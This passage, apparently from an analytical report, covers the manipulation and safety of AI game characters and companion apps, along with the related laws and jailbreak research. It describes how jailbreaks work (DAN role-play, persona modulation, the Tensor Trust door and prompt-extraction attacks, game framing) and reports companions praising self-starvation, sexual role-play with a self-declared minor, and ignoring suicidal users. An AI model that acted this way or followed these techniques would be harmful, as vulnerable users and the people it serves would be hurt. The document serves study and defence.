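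The judge also blocked actions it should have allowed. It wouldn't let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical. It stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do the same. Five of the nine players felt the system tended to misunderstand what they were trying to do, although the paper attributes this partly to the short history the game master receives.

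Some of the forbidden actions in the test resemble good play. In one, the player explains that his character, an experienced thief, knows how to open simple locks without tools. The researchers class this as an attack that adds context to make an action seem valid. Many human game masters would call it a reasonable idea and ask for a dice roll. A referee that rejects every such argument will protect the rules but limit the players' inventiveness, which is much of the reason for having a game master.

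Other cases hardly need a judge. In several of the test messages, the player tries to open a chest two squares away. The software already keeps a map divided into squares and calculates which characters and objects are close enough to interact, so a line of code could check the distance. No joke or appeal to an imaginary rulebook would affect the result. That would leave the judge to handle debatable cases, such as the thief and his lock.

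## Companion apps, where users want a different character

A game developer can check a player's claim against the game state, but a companion app has no such record of what its character should be like. Koei Tecmo could at least decide what was out of character for Ryza, because it owned the character. On companion apps, the people with a say often disagree. Many users wrote their character themselves or picked one that another user wrote, and the platform then added limits that some of them reject. If a user gets her character past such a limit, the platform considers it misuse, but she may see it as only restoring the character she made.

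Replika shows how deeply users and developers can disagree about a companion's character. Each user of the app has one companion, who can be a friend or a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, soon after Italy's data-protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Companions that had flirted for months began to change the subject. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion was no longer the same one, mourned the old one and thought less of the new one. For these users, the developer's update was what broke the companion's role.

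In March 2023, Luka restored the earlier behaviour, but only for people who had joined before February. The Italian authority fined the company €5 million in 2025. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested paid accounts with the companion set as a boyfriend or girlfriend and found that sexual role-play was still possible. Replika sometimes continued even when the role-play turned violent.

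### Jailbreaks, escalation and agreement

A companion can behave badly because a user jailbreaks it, deliberately getting past a filter by, for example, rewording a refused request until the character complies. A user and a character can also escalate together, each reply going a little further than the last, without the user having planned where it would lead. And a character can behave badly by being warm and supportive, as its designers intended, when a user tells it that she doesn't deserve to eat. A developer who looks only for attacks will miss this last case, because the user hasn't attacked anything.

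These cases are harder to separate in practice. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 16 adults in Australia described how they use role-play companions. One man repeatedly started sexual conversations and said he had to be "very careful" about going further, because the system would give him anything. The researchers call this deliberate boundary testing, although hardly anything seems to have limited him except his own restraint. They put in the same category a participant who only wanted to vent but had chosen a harsh character. The two grew steadily nastier to each other, and the participant stayed angry afterwards and became blunter with real people. That sounds much more like escalation than testing. A third participant complained that characters became sexual when the participant wasn't looking for it, the reverse of the usual case in which the user pushes and the character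 resists.

### Meta's celebrity voices

Meta's characters raised the same question about children. The company had paid to use the voices of the actresses Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena, and had assured them it would keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports on hundreds of test conversations over several months. Meta's assistant, speaking as Cena, took part in sexual role-play with a tester who said she was 14. Some user-written characters posed as children in sexual scenarios with adults. The assistant often refused at first, but testers could regularly overcome the refusal by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

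Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the use was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, a figure that EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* repeats.

Meta has a point about frequency, since reporters who set out to find bad conversations can't show how common they are. But its own figure, which amounts to 200 responses per million, doesn't settle the question either, because Meta didn't give the facts needed to tell whether a few teenagers or many received them. The figure also depends on how Meta identified sexual content.

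A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who said they were 13. That weakens the suggestion that only hours of manipulation could produce such results. A child might also ask to return to an earlier scene without trying to defeat a safeguard.

Meta's policy allowed some of this behaviour. According to people familiar with the decision, the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after a 2023 hacking competition, in which its chatbot proved harder to manipulate into misbehaving than its rivals but also duller. Staff warned then that the exemption would expose minors to such content. (Meta denies that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, resisted safeguards.) Sexual role-play was therefore an intended feature for adults, but its use with a 14-year-old was a failure that Meta's own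 staff had predicted. Calling it a jailbreak puts too much of the responsibility on the user.

Meta changed the product after seeing the findings. It gave users registered as teenagers a version of the assistant that wouldn't go beyond kissing, and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. But shortly before publication, The Wall Street Journal found that the assistant still often allowed romantic scenes with users who said they were underage. According to Fortune (2025), Meta announced in October 2025 that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default show only what a PG-13 film might, and that the limits would also cover AI chats.

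### When support does the harm

Juneja and Lomidze looked for harm that occurs without the user attacking the model. They devised nine personas: people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users; *CompanionSafe* also used a language model for this. Each persona got to know its companion over 40 exchanges, then took it through nine risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 judged whether each reply was harmful, and its judgements matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250.

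The judge found 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, and 35.7% of the 1,586 from Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other users have created. Replika supported or echoed the persona in 90.9% of its replies and set a boundary in 1.4%. When a persona with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika praised her sense of responsibility and promised to help her stick to the plan.

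When a persona said it planned to do something dangerous, supportive replies were harmful 71.8% of the time on Replika and 60.3% on Character.AI. When it expressed a harmful belief, the figures were 13.8% and 34.6%. Much of Character.AI's worse total may therefore come from going along with people's beliefs about themselves or others rather than with their plans.

The researchers chose personas and situations that were likely to cause trouble, so neither total estimates how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. Yet the totals probably understate the rate within those situations. Nine personas with nine scenarios of 15 turns would produce only 1,215 replies, so the 1,674 from Replika must include many of the harmless opening exchanges. The figures for single scenarios are even less reliable. Replika gave no harmful replies when a persona spoke of active suicidal thoughts, but that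 result is based on about 30 replies.

It did far worse in a test about suicide. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose chatbots in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people in Singapore, among them two teenagers and an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or had begun to plan it. GPT-5.4 flagged replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming that a situation was hopeless or displacing the user's human relationships, and could flag one reply for several kinds.

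| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character card seems to have mattered less than the product behind it, since a therapist character did no better than a bully character. Grok, a general model, performed like the companions, so the divide isn't simply between companions and general models. The comparison can't separate the effects of the underlying model, its system prompt and the rest of the product.

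Liao and colleagues call the companions' harm "crisis-agnostic", meaning that a companion behaved no more safely when it recognised that the user was in crisis. But the stage of the crisis did matter. Replika averaged 6.0 flags per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 18.0 with those who had a plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The judge may have flagged more readily when users talked explicitly about a plan, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5.5's drop. Across the companion apps, the behaviour that increased most was taking the place of professional care. Two of the six experts who reviewed the judge's definitions disagreed with the one for this behaviour, and the researchers later revised the definitions.

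Approval of the definitions doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly, and the judge came from the same company as one of the safest models in the table. These problems could change the order of products with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and over 75%. The test didn't measure how any of these replies would affect a real person in the same state.

### Two weeks with real users

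Deng and colleagues followed 102 adults who had used role-play companions before, for 14 days. The researchers couldn't record conversations on Character.AI, so they rebuilt popular characters from it on their own platform, using GPT-4.1. Participants talked to a character every day for a week and then stopped for a week. They reported their mood by emoji at login and after five and ten minutes of chat, and filled in a depression questionnaire on days 0, 7 and 14.

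Participants' mood improved during the sessions, although the improvement could have been due to chance among the 12 people whose main difficulty was social anxiety. Over the week of use, depression scores fell for the 23 most distressed participants and for 10 with milder distress. The scores of those 10 rose again the following week. Deng and colleagues conclude that companions can bring short-term relief while masking a longer-term decline.

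That conclusion needs better evidence. It rests largely on ten people, and the statistics reported for their relapse are inconsistent. The paper gives a Z value of 1.05 with a p-value of 0.040, but a Z of 1.05 would normally mean a p-value of about 0.29. The study also had no comparison group without a companion. People who feel unusually low when they join a study tend to improve anyway, and some would have got worse again in the second week whatever they did.

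In the conversations themselves, an automatic filter flagged 24.1% of exchanges among the 57 participants with few psychological difficulties and 6% to 11% in the other three groups. Two researchers checked the filter's results. Most flags were for violence or harassment, and many of these exchanges look like ordinary play. In one, a participant and a villain from a Japanese comic gloat over an enemy they have cut to pieces. In another, flagged as harassment, Spider-Man's successor Miles Morales agrees that the rich are "fat cats". An app that punished users for every flag would punish those with few psychological difficulties most often.

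Sexual exchanges were rare, at 0.2% or less in every group, although they came up readily in the interviews. Participants knew that researchers were storing what they typed, and the characters refused explicit requests. One character, the cartoon demon Angel Dust, turned down a crude advance with a joke about not working for free, and the participant's mood score dropped from five to three. The study excluded people under 18 and people in psychiatric treatment, the groups lawmakers worry about most.

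### When a character should leave its role

Angel Dust refused in character, which is the better way to handle most unwanted requests because the user can keep talking to the character while the developer's limit still holds. But in a crisis, someone who has said she wants to die needs to know that the advice to call a helpline is serious, and if a pirate character recites the number, she could take it as part of the game. The character should say plainly that it is an AI, ask whether she is in immediate danger and tell her how to reach a person. It can do this kindly. She may have confided in this character because it was easy to talk to, and a sudden block of official text might end the conversation when she needs help.

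Users need more than warmth in conversations about suicidal thoughts. The companion apps offered sympathetic listening at about 60% of the general models' level, but their coverage of referrals to crisis help was 5.4%, against 82.9% for the general models.

It isn't always clear that a user is in crisis. In Deng and colleagues' study, a participant from the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug-making teacher from *Breaking Bad*, whether he had preferred death to prison. The character said he had and gave a speech about going out on his own terms. That answer is true to the character, and a fan might have asked out of curiosity. The platform could not tell whether this user was really asking about themselves. A sensible reply would be a short answer about the story followed by a question about the user, which would barely inconvenience a curious fan.

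A character should also leave its role when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. It should stay in role if the user asks "Are you a man or a ghost?" in the middle of a haunted-house story, but tell the truth to a user who is deciding whether to leave her husband for it. If it can't tell whether the question is sincere, it should answer truthfully, because the user can easily resume the story.

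The law mostly deals with this by requiring a notice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes operators of companion chatbots tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled. A clear label on the screen would seem to satisfy that rule even if the character kept insisting it was human. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, also requires operators to prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Taken literally, that requirement might also stop a character in a story from saying he is a man to an adult who knows he is artificial and enjoys the fiction.

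### Minors and the law

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. Early in 2026, the company and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of its chatbots, including some about deaths, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. All twelve states require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

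California then went much further for children. Under Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, an operator must either establish each user's age or treat everyone as a child. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be human or conscious. By default, children get at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the companion can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with a partial exception from the age of 16. Much of the law restricts what companion apps were designed to do, so it addresses the harm that Juneja and Lomidze measured, which a ban on jailbreaking would not.

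Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the law takes effect in January (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It deletes the older protections for known minors, including a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. As written, the law seems to let those protections lapse six months before their replacements start.

New York's blunter law, signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. One of these features is any output suggesting that the companion is a real or fictional character who is human. The law covers any generative system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, and its exemptions don't mention games. Read literally, it would forbid Joss to tell a 15-year-old in New York that he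 is a guard with a sore back. The state's attorney general can issue rules that might narrow this. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

California exempts video-game characters, but only if they are limited to the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. A player who talks a character into one of those subjects has arguably shown that the exemption doesn't apply. This could matter for a teammate who remembers the player from match to match, but should matter little for a shopkeeper who forgets everyone after each round, since the law covers only characters able to sustain a relationship. Companions face a similar problem in Connecticut,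 which forbids offering one to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. An operator whose users post their jailbreaks online would find it hard to claim that it hadn't foreseen those interactions.

No one yet knows whether any of this has made companions safer. No published study seems to have compared the apps' behaviour before and after the laws, or followed the teenagers whom Character.AI turned away, some of whom may have moved to an app with weaker age checks. Liao and colleagues collected their conversations in mid-2026, when California already required operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and still found few referrals. But their simulated users lived in Singapore, where operators need not follow California's rules, and a transcript might not include a notice that appears outside the character's replies. From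 July 2027 operators must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but they don't have to estimate how many they should have issued. A low number could therefore mean that few users were in crisis or that the app missed many who were.

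## How these attacks compare with jailbreaks in safety research

Safety researchers usually test whether a trick can get a model to comply with a request its maker trained it to refuse, such as one for help with fraud or malware. This is narrower than testing how a companion character treats a distressed user or whether a guard character hands over a gate pass. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey 116 attacks and 63 defences. They report both the attack success rate, which is the share of these attempts that succeed, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses wholly or in part.

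### What counts as help

Researchers disagree about which replies count as help. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disguised 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods and put them to GPT-4o mini. After discarding obvious refusals, they labelled 330 replies by hand, counting a reply as a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely. They then judged the same replies using the methods of earlier studies.

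The scores Huang and colleagues report imply that 73 of the 330 replies (22%) met their standard. A method called JailbreakRadar would have counted about 305 (92%), because it tends to treat any agreeable answer as a success. Another method, which looks for refusal phrases and then applies the guard model Llama Guard, would have counted none. Huang and colleagues' standard is strict, and half an answer about explosives could fail it and still do harm. But the large differences between these counts are a good reason not to compare success rates from different studies.

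### From "Do Anything Now" to automated attacks

Role-play was one of the first popular jailbreaks. "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts told ChatGPT to play an AI with no rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts of this and other kinds that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens, and often combined several tricks. The best five succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

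The researchers tested 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Across six models, the prompts worked best for political lobbying and legal opinions, which are much less dangerous than bomb-making. Even this early work therefore covered both dangerous requests and requests that only broke company policy, much as a game's content rules do.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, those prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Epic's first hotfixes for Darth Vader seem to have had the same weakness.

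*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) automated the role-play by using a language model to write prompts that gave the target a personality willing to answer harmful questions. The share of GPT-4's replies that were harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.5%, and *The Assistant Axis* later found even higher rates with open models.

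Researchers now treat role-play as one technique among many. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks into seven families, grouping role-play with invented stories and requests disguised as games or research. They based this partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked a small Italian model. Some of the students had to break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt or extract a hidden word, which is closer to getting a secret out of Joss, the invented gate guard, than to getting bomb instructions. *SoK* (2026), another survey, also has seven types, including attacks written and refined by a second language model and attacks spread over several turns.

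### How well current models resist

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's recent models with 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without safety training wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful.

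| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that learns from the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The old prompts hardly work any more, at least on these models. But the persuasive rewordings also include role-play and hypothetical situations, so a pretext written for a particular request still works fairly often when a stock script fails. OpenAI also reports fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks separately for GPT-6 Astra.

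Fable 5.1 was much less resistant to persuasion than its predecessor. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference, but it wouldn't explain why Fable 5.1 was safer than its predecessor on child-safety requests under automated search. A studio that moves its characters to a newer model can't assume they will be harder to manipulate.

These rates are for models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. They also include harmful replies that vary widely in seriousness, so they don't contradict Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

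Many games use smaller, cheaper models, for which the evidence is less encouraging. In Mia and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B helped with only 3.67% of plainly worded harmful requests. On a different set of requests, nine jailbreak methods succeeded 34% of the time on average against an undefended test agent, and the best succeeded 76% of the time. Refusing direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist disguised ones. However, Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks because they can't follow the instructions.

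### The two settings side by side

Most of the players in earlier sections wanted something different from what these tests measure.

| | Jailbreaks in safety research | Steering a character |
|---|---|---|
| User's aim | Help with something dangerous or forbidden | A joke, a clip, a reward, a secret or a different story |
| Limit crossed | The model's safety training | Usually the developer's rules on role, content or authority |
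| Skill needed | Little against weak models; against strong ones, a tailored pretext or an automated attacker | Often no more than a pun, a lie or a swear word |
| Who may suffer | Mainly people outside the conversation | Often nobody; otherwise the brand, the actor, other players or the user |
| Measure of success | Share of harmful requests that the model helps with, according to a judge | Usually none; players post the replies that worked |
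| Cost of a repair | Refusals of harmless requests, slower replies, sometimes a delayed release | A less responsive character, extra game code, staff time |

The columns overlap in places, since a companion that encourages someone to starve herself may do as much harm as anything in the first column.

In either setting, a fix can also block harmless uses. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls in 2026, and that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep a strong model from helping with cyberattacks, but harder to justify when the aim is to keep a shopkeeper character from discussing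 tomatoes.

In tests by Mia and colleagues, two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests to zero, but they also refused every harmless request in the same test. A character with either defence would avoid swearing, revealing secrets and giving away rewards only by refusing everything. When the researchers weighed safety against usefulness and speed, the setup with no defence ranked among the best three for both models.

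### When fiction is the product

In a typical role-play jailbreak, the user disguises a harmful request as fiction, for example by asking for a scene in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. Customers of a character product have paid for the fiction itself.

One way to tell a jailbreak from an attack on a character is to remove the story and see what the user still has. The chemist's recipe, if it is real, works just as well without the chemist. But if Joss threatens to feed a player to the wolves, removing the story leaves nothing useful. JailMeter applies a similar test by splitting a reply into pieces, discarding those irrelevant to the harmful question, and judging the rest. It discards elements such as the voice, setting and plot as noise, although these are what a game developer sells.

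A model maker could block many role-play jailbreaks by training its models to distrust any request to pretend. That would disable character products, because the system prompt that creates Joss is itself a request to pretend. Narrower training could also harm these products. One pretext that worked on Fable 5.1 was a novelist writing a violent scene, and two of the model's weakest areas were gore and insulting speech, where attacks succeeded about 27% of the time. A model maker might want to lower those figures, but players of a horror game ask for violent scenes, and Darth Vader is supposed to insult people.

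Judging a reply with the story removed works better for finding harmful information than for finding other kinds of harm. A slur in James Earl Jones's voice contains no dangerous knowledge, and most of the damage comes from people hearing that voice say it. When a companion praises a user for skipping meals, the harm depends on the user's trust in the character, which a judge can't see once the character is removed. Developers need to consider both the character and the listener when they judge these replies.

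In both settings, though, a judge who reads only the opening of a reply, or only its attitude, will miss some failures. Franco found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed harmful replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, then supplied the harmful content. Similarly, Vader repeated a player's swear word when reproaching her for it.

### A game as a disguise for something real

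A shopkeeper in a game still runs on a general language model that may contain a lot of information about real weapons and fraud, so a player can also use the character for an ordinary jailbreak.

Telling a model that it is in a game can weaken its refusals on tasks unrelated to games. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), models that refused a real-world military task involving drone images usually complied when the researchers presented it as a game. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that GPT-6 Astra's compliance rose from 6% to 92%.

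Vals AI's researchers had to lie about the game, whereas Joss's system prompt says truthfully that he belongs to one. A player who wants dangerous information from him may therefore already have part of the pretext. How much this helps is unclear, because the tests asked models to find targets in images, not to answer a player's questions in character. Still, the safety rates a model maker reports for its plain assistant may not hold for a character, so a developer would have to measure them again with her own prompt.

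### Twenty failures in two million conversations

Safety tests at least record unsuccessful attempts, which clips like those of Vader leave out. Twenty clips of a character swearing might come from 2,000 conversations, a rate of 1%, or from two million, a rate of one in 100,000. People on social media would see the same twenty clips in both cases, even though the second character swears a thousand times less often.

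A reliable character will still produce clips if enough people talk to it. Suppose Joss fails in one conversation out of every 100,000, and players have two million conversations with him. The expected number of failures is

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20.

The failure rate would have to fall to about one in 2.9 million for even a 50% chance of no failures. No developer is likely to achieve that with a character that answers freely, so the appearance of a clip is very weak evidence of how carefully the developer built the character.

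She would also struggle to show before release that Joss fails in no more than one in 100,000 conversations. If her testers have 10,000 conversations without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000, which would allow up to 600 failures in two million conversations. They would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence. Simulated players could supply that many conversations, but the result would apply to real players only if the simulated ones behaved like them.

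These calculations assume that conversations are independent. That assumption fails when somebody posts a trick that works, because thousands of players may try it the same evening. The failure rate then rises even though Joss has not changed.

Franco warns that success rates of a few per cent produce a steady stream of harmful replies when a model has millions of conversations a day. But those rates apply only to attacks, and most conversations aren't attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a serious attempt and 8% of attempts succeeded, two million conversations would yield 160 harmful replies. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be one or two. Companies could estimate this share from their own records, if they keep any, but outsiders can't estimate it from clips or laboratory tests.

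### What players of Tensor Trust taught researchers

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game built around attacking a language model. Each player guards a bank account with written instructions that must make GPT-3.5 Turbo reply "access granted" when it receives a secret access code, and at no other time. Other players, who can see neither the code nor the instructions, try to get in. If they succeed, they take part of the owner's money, and if they fail, the owner earns a little. The researchers released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

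Without the access code, players could make their accounts perfectly safe by telling the model never to grant access. The researchers wanted the game to resemble real applications, which have to keep serving legitimate users, so their tests measure both how often a model resists attacks and how often it accepts the right code. A game developer should test Joss the same way, because if he never gave anyone a pass, he would be completely secure but would also shut out players who have a wolf pelt.

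Toyer and colleagues distinguish hijacking, in which an attacker gets access without the code, from extraction, in which the model reveals enough for the attacker to work the code out. Hijacking is roughly like getting a game character to give an unearned reward, and extraction is roughly like getting it to leak a secret. Players often wrote the code into their own instructions, so attackers learned to extract the instructions first and then type the code.

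The researchers used software to sort 3,912 successful attacks by strategy. By this rough count, 374 directly asked or ordered the model to give up its instructions or grant access, and 109 asked it to play a sentient door with a new access code. Most players used direct requests in the first weeks, but many later switched to the door role-play, and then to a rare word that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat and that often made it ignore its instructions. The strategies spread because players studied successful attacks on their own accounts and reused the best parts. So a defence that worked in the first week could fail in the fifth, even if its owner hadn't changed it.

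Many of the attacks also worked on other models, and some of the strategies worked on real applications unrelated to the game. The comparison between models is biased towards attacks that transfer, because the researchers kept only those that worked on at least two of three reference models. All of these models are now old, and a trick that relies on one model's trouble with one word probably doesn't work on newer ones. The door attack may have lasted better because it gives the model a new role with new rules, much as a player does when she persuades Joss that the captain has changed the orders.

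Studios could run a similar contest on a character before release. The entrants would be volunteers who enjoy breaking things, so they would succeed more often than ordinary players. But the studio would have a record of every attempt, including those that failed.

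## Platform rules and game designs that limit the damage

A platform that lets anyone build characters can't test them all before release, as a studio can with its own. Epic faced this problem in 2026, a year after its trouble with Darth Vader, when it gave Fortnite's outside developers a tool called conversations. They use it to add characters with live dialogue to islands, the games they build and publish inside Fortnite.

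### From an experiment to published islands

Epic Games released the tool as an experiment on 16 April 2026. Developers could build and test characters but couldn't publish them, and a watermark marked their projects as unfinished. Epic said replies were slower than it expected in the final release. In July, it announced that publication would open on the 30th, which it did, and warned that it might limit usage later.

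Epic has switched from Google's Gemini to the self-hosted models mentioned on its current help page. It doesn't seem to have announced when, but 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026) still named Gemini on 18 July. A developer who tested her character in the spring may therefore have used a different model from the one her players now talk to.

Because Epic hosts the models, it can decide when they change, and it could use methods such as activation capping, which need access to a model's internals. But the help page doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't look up how well they resist manipulation.

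### Rules for the people who build characters

Most of the written rules apply to developers rather than players. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) makes developers responsible for their islands, and those who break the rules on conversations can lose their accounts.

Epic's bans on romantic partners and on personas that give medical or mental-health guidance keep the most obvious companion products off the platform, but they cover only what the developer designs. If a player flirts with a barista the developer wrote to sell coffee, the developer has broken neither ban, and Epic's safety systems have to handle the flirting.

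The ban on evading those systems is also aimed at developers, such as one who words the prompt for a foul-mouthed persona to get it past the filters. It doesn't cover a player who tricks an innocent persona into swearing. SpiralAI's terms for the Ryza app, by contrast, apply to users.

A persona must also suit its island's age rating. Across Fortnite, developers may include occasional mild profanity and innuendo, but not hateful language, sexual expletives or any reference to alcohol, tobacco or illegal drugs. An innkeeper who offers a traveller ale would break this rule, as would a character who answers the question about British cigarettes that players used to trick Vader, even without using a slur.

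Epic's rules make developers responsible for their "personas, prompts, and character designs" but don't specify who is responsible for a line that a player coaxed out of a character. If Epic punished developers for every such line, popular characters would be the riskiest to build, because more players would try to trick them. It would be fairer to judge developers on whether their prompt invited the line, or whether they knew of the trick and did nothing.

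Developers may not mislead players either. Epic Games gives the example of claiming to record a player's voice, which the tool can't do. A spy character who claims to have recorded the player would therefore be a problem, although a model could easily generate that claim on its own.

Epic Games locks the voices and personas of 17 Fortnite characters, so developers can't rewrite them as bigots or salesmen. Players can still talk the characters into misbehaving. Locking gives Epic a single version of each character to test, but any mistake in that version reaches every island. When publication opened, the locked character Red Ruin Joni was introducing herself as Helsie Midnight without any player having steered her into it. Epic told developers that they couldn't correct this themselves and scheduled a fix for 20 August, three weeks later.

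Epic doesn't support conversations on brand islands. It hasn't explained why, but the exclusion avoids repeating the combination that caused trouble with Vader, in which players could say anything to a famous licensed character. LEGO Fortnite had earlier used a less drastic restriction. Its two AI-voiced characters reacted to gifts and gestures, but players couldn't speak to them, according to Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life*. Players can't use a pun or a false story to steer such a character, but a model still writes its lines, so it can say something unsuitable without being led.

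### Filters, parents and reports

Epic's safety layers and filters target forbidden content in a character's replies, no matter who caused it. They matter most when neither the developer nor the player meant any harm. Epic hasn't published how they work, how often they miss such content or how often they block a harmless line. It also hasn't shown how reliably characters direct players who mention self-harm to professional help. Companion apps did very badly at this in a test by Liao, Lim and colleagues.

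Parental permission keeps some children away from AI characters, though it doesn't make the characters safer. Epic Games' *Parental Controls* describes a setting called AI Permissions, which determines whether a child can talk or write to AI features, including characters. Children with a Cabined Account, Epic's restricted account for younger players, need a parent to finish setting up the account first. Players also need voice chat switched on to talk to a character, according to Epic Games' *Designing a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. Parents who allow these conversations may therefore also have to allow some contact with other players, though they can limit it to friends.

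Children may also overhear characters. With Vader, switching off the AI setting stopped a child from hearing him as well as from speaking to him, Dark Horizons reported in 2025. Epic Games' *v41.20 Known Issues and Pre-Release Updates* shows that players on the new islands normally hear each other's questions and the character's answers, because it lists muted players' inability to do so as a bug. Epic hasn't made clear whether the parental setting also silences a character who is answering somebody else.

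Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* explains that players can report a character through Fortnite's menu by choosing "Conversational AI" as the subject. Epic then receives a text log of the exchange, which it uses to improve the safeguards. The log includes what the player said first, so Epic can see any trick used to get the response. This is an improvement on Vader's first morning, when Epic kept no transcript to check clips against.

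Players report only some failures. A player who deliberately gets a character to swear is more likely to post the clip than to report it, and a child may not know that the character did anything wrong. A small number of reports could therefore mean either that characters behave well or that many failures go unreported.

Players face few new restraints. Vader would leave a squad if somebody kept trying to make him break his instructions, but Epic doesn't seem to have announced an equivalent for island characters. A developer could build one, for example by having the model flag repeated abuse and the game's code end the conversation, but would have to do so without seeing what players say. The two measures Epic announced for developers are the share of players who talk to characters and how often they do. Either could be high because players enjoy a character or because they have found they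 can break it.

Epic has published no evaluation of any of these measures. No incident like Vader's seems to have made the news since 30 July, which is mildly encouraging. But a character on one of many islands attracts far less attention than Darth Vader speaking in James Earl Jones's voice, so its failures could easily go unnoticed.

### Games in which persuasion is the point

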